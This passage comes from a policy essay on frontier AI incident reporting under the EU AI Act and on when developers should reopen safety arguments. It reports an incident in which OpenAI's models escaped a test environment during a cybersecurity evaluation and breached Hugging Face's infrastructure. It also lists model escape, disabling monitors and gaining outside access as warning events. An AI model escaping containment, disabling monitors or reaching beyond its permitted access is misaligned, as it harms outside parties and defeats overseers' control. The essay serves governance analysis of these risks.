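Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, makes a related complaint about the biology tests for the next version. He agrees that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed Anthropic's second biology threshold, but asks what result would have counted as crossing it. Unless the developer specifies this before the test, it can decide afterwards that a high score fell short of the threshold.

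The AI Act also requires these developers to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules for such models. The Code sets a deadline for the first report according to the harm:

| Harm in which the model was involved | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model or its escape | 5 days |
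| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

As in Article 73, which covers high-risk systems, there is no exception for harms the developer expected.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly and to the AI Office, though lawyers and commentators still disagree about whether it had to.

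*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) doubts that the Act required a report even for this incident. One difficulty is that the Act exempts the testing of models before they go on the market. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raises the question of whether the rules apply at all to a model that escapes from a test.

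The Act is also not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Euractiv reports that OpenAI filed no formal report about a later discovery, the "RubyGems" incident, although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company.

The case for reporting the Hugging Face incident is stronger. The Code lists serious cybersecurity breaches separately from deaths and damage, and a model breaking into another company's systems counts as one. The exemption for testing makes sense while a test stays inside the laboratory, but this incident harmed an outside company. Still, a developer would have had a respectable legal argument for not reporting it.

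California officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. State law counts a loss of control as a critical incident if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt.

Such thresholds measure an incident's severity but don't account for what people can learn from it. The escape did limited damage, but it proved that a test environment could fail to contain the models inside it. Developers rely on containment whenever they test dangerous abilities, so the incident is relevant to the safety arguments for many models. A reporting rule should cover any event that contradicts a major claim in the developer's safety argument, even if the event harms nobody.

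Reporting is also only a first step. GovAI points out that the EU does not require an independent investigation, and that the investigations of the Hugging Face breach were voluntary and limited. In *AI Goes Off Script*, Fischer and Presta (2026) observe that companies now decide what, when and how to report.

The AI Office has since judged the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, writes that the questions cover how many incidents occurred, where they affected the EU, and how the companies have changed their risk assessments and safety practices. These are good questions for reopening a safety argument because they go beyond repairing the fault. An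 open letter to EU leaders, also described by Uuk, calls for the EU to develop the capacity to check the companies' answers, since the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves.

In the September system card, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Neither term has a number attached, so outsiders cannot tell how large the change was or how many more incidents would move the assessment to "moderate".

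### One event that should never happen

No risk is zero, so a developer that accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe each year accepts that one could occur. If ten developers each accept that chance for twenty years, there is a 2% chance of at least one catastrophe, even if every estimate is correct. This is an objection to the view, held by some people, that a single occurrence of a harm that must never happen always reopens the safety argument.

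One catastrophe cannot prove the estimate wrong, as the reply says, but it can be very strong evidence against it. Suppose someone was 99% sure of the 1 in 10,000 figure but thought that, if it was wrong, the true chance was 1 in 10. After a catastrophe in the first year, they should be 91% sure the figure was wrong. To still think it more likely right than wrong, they would have needed to be more than 99.9% sure of it beforehand. If the only alternative they considered was 1 in 1,000, their doubt would rise only from 1% to about 9%, but few people could rule out every higher chance. For frontier models, 99.9% confidence in any such estimate would be unreasonable, because their developers recently misjudged whether test environments were isolated from the internet.

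The developer also has a practical reason to reopen the argument every time. Reopening it means establishing what caused the event and checking that the assumptions still hold, and the developer can call the event bad luck only after doing both. The developer may still accept the argument afterwards. Whether to keep the model in use in the meantime is a separate decision, but when a repeat could kill thousands of people, the developer should have to show that continuing is safe.

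It is also doubtful whether a developer is entitled to accept such a risk. HSE's upper limit for members of the public is a 1 in 10,000 risk of death a year. If a single possible catastrophe exposed everyone on Earth to that risk, the expected toll would be about 800,000 deaths a year. HSE recognised that limits for individuals are not enough and proposed a stricter approach to accidents that could kill many people at once. Ministers made the decision about Canvey Island, whereas under the Code of Practice the developer sets the criteria and makes the first judgement, which the AI Office can challenge.

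Waiting for a catastrophe is a poor way to discover that a safety argument was wrong, but testing cannot fully replace the evidence a catastrophe would provide. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure occurs less than once in 100 million tasks would take about 300 million tasks without a failure. Anthropic accepts that some behaviours are too rare for any feasible number of test runs to characterise well. Developers should therefore decide beforehand which lesser events will reopen the argument, such as a model escaping from a test environment, disabling a monitor or gaining access to outside systems. Several of these have already happened, and investigators can study them while the damage is still small.
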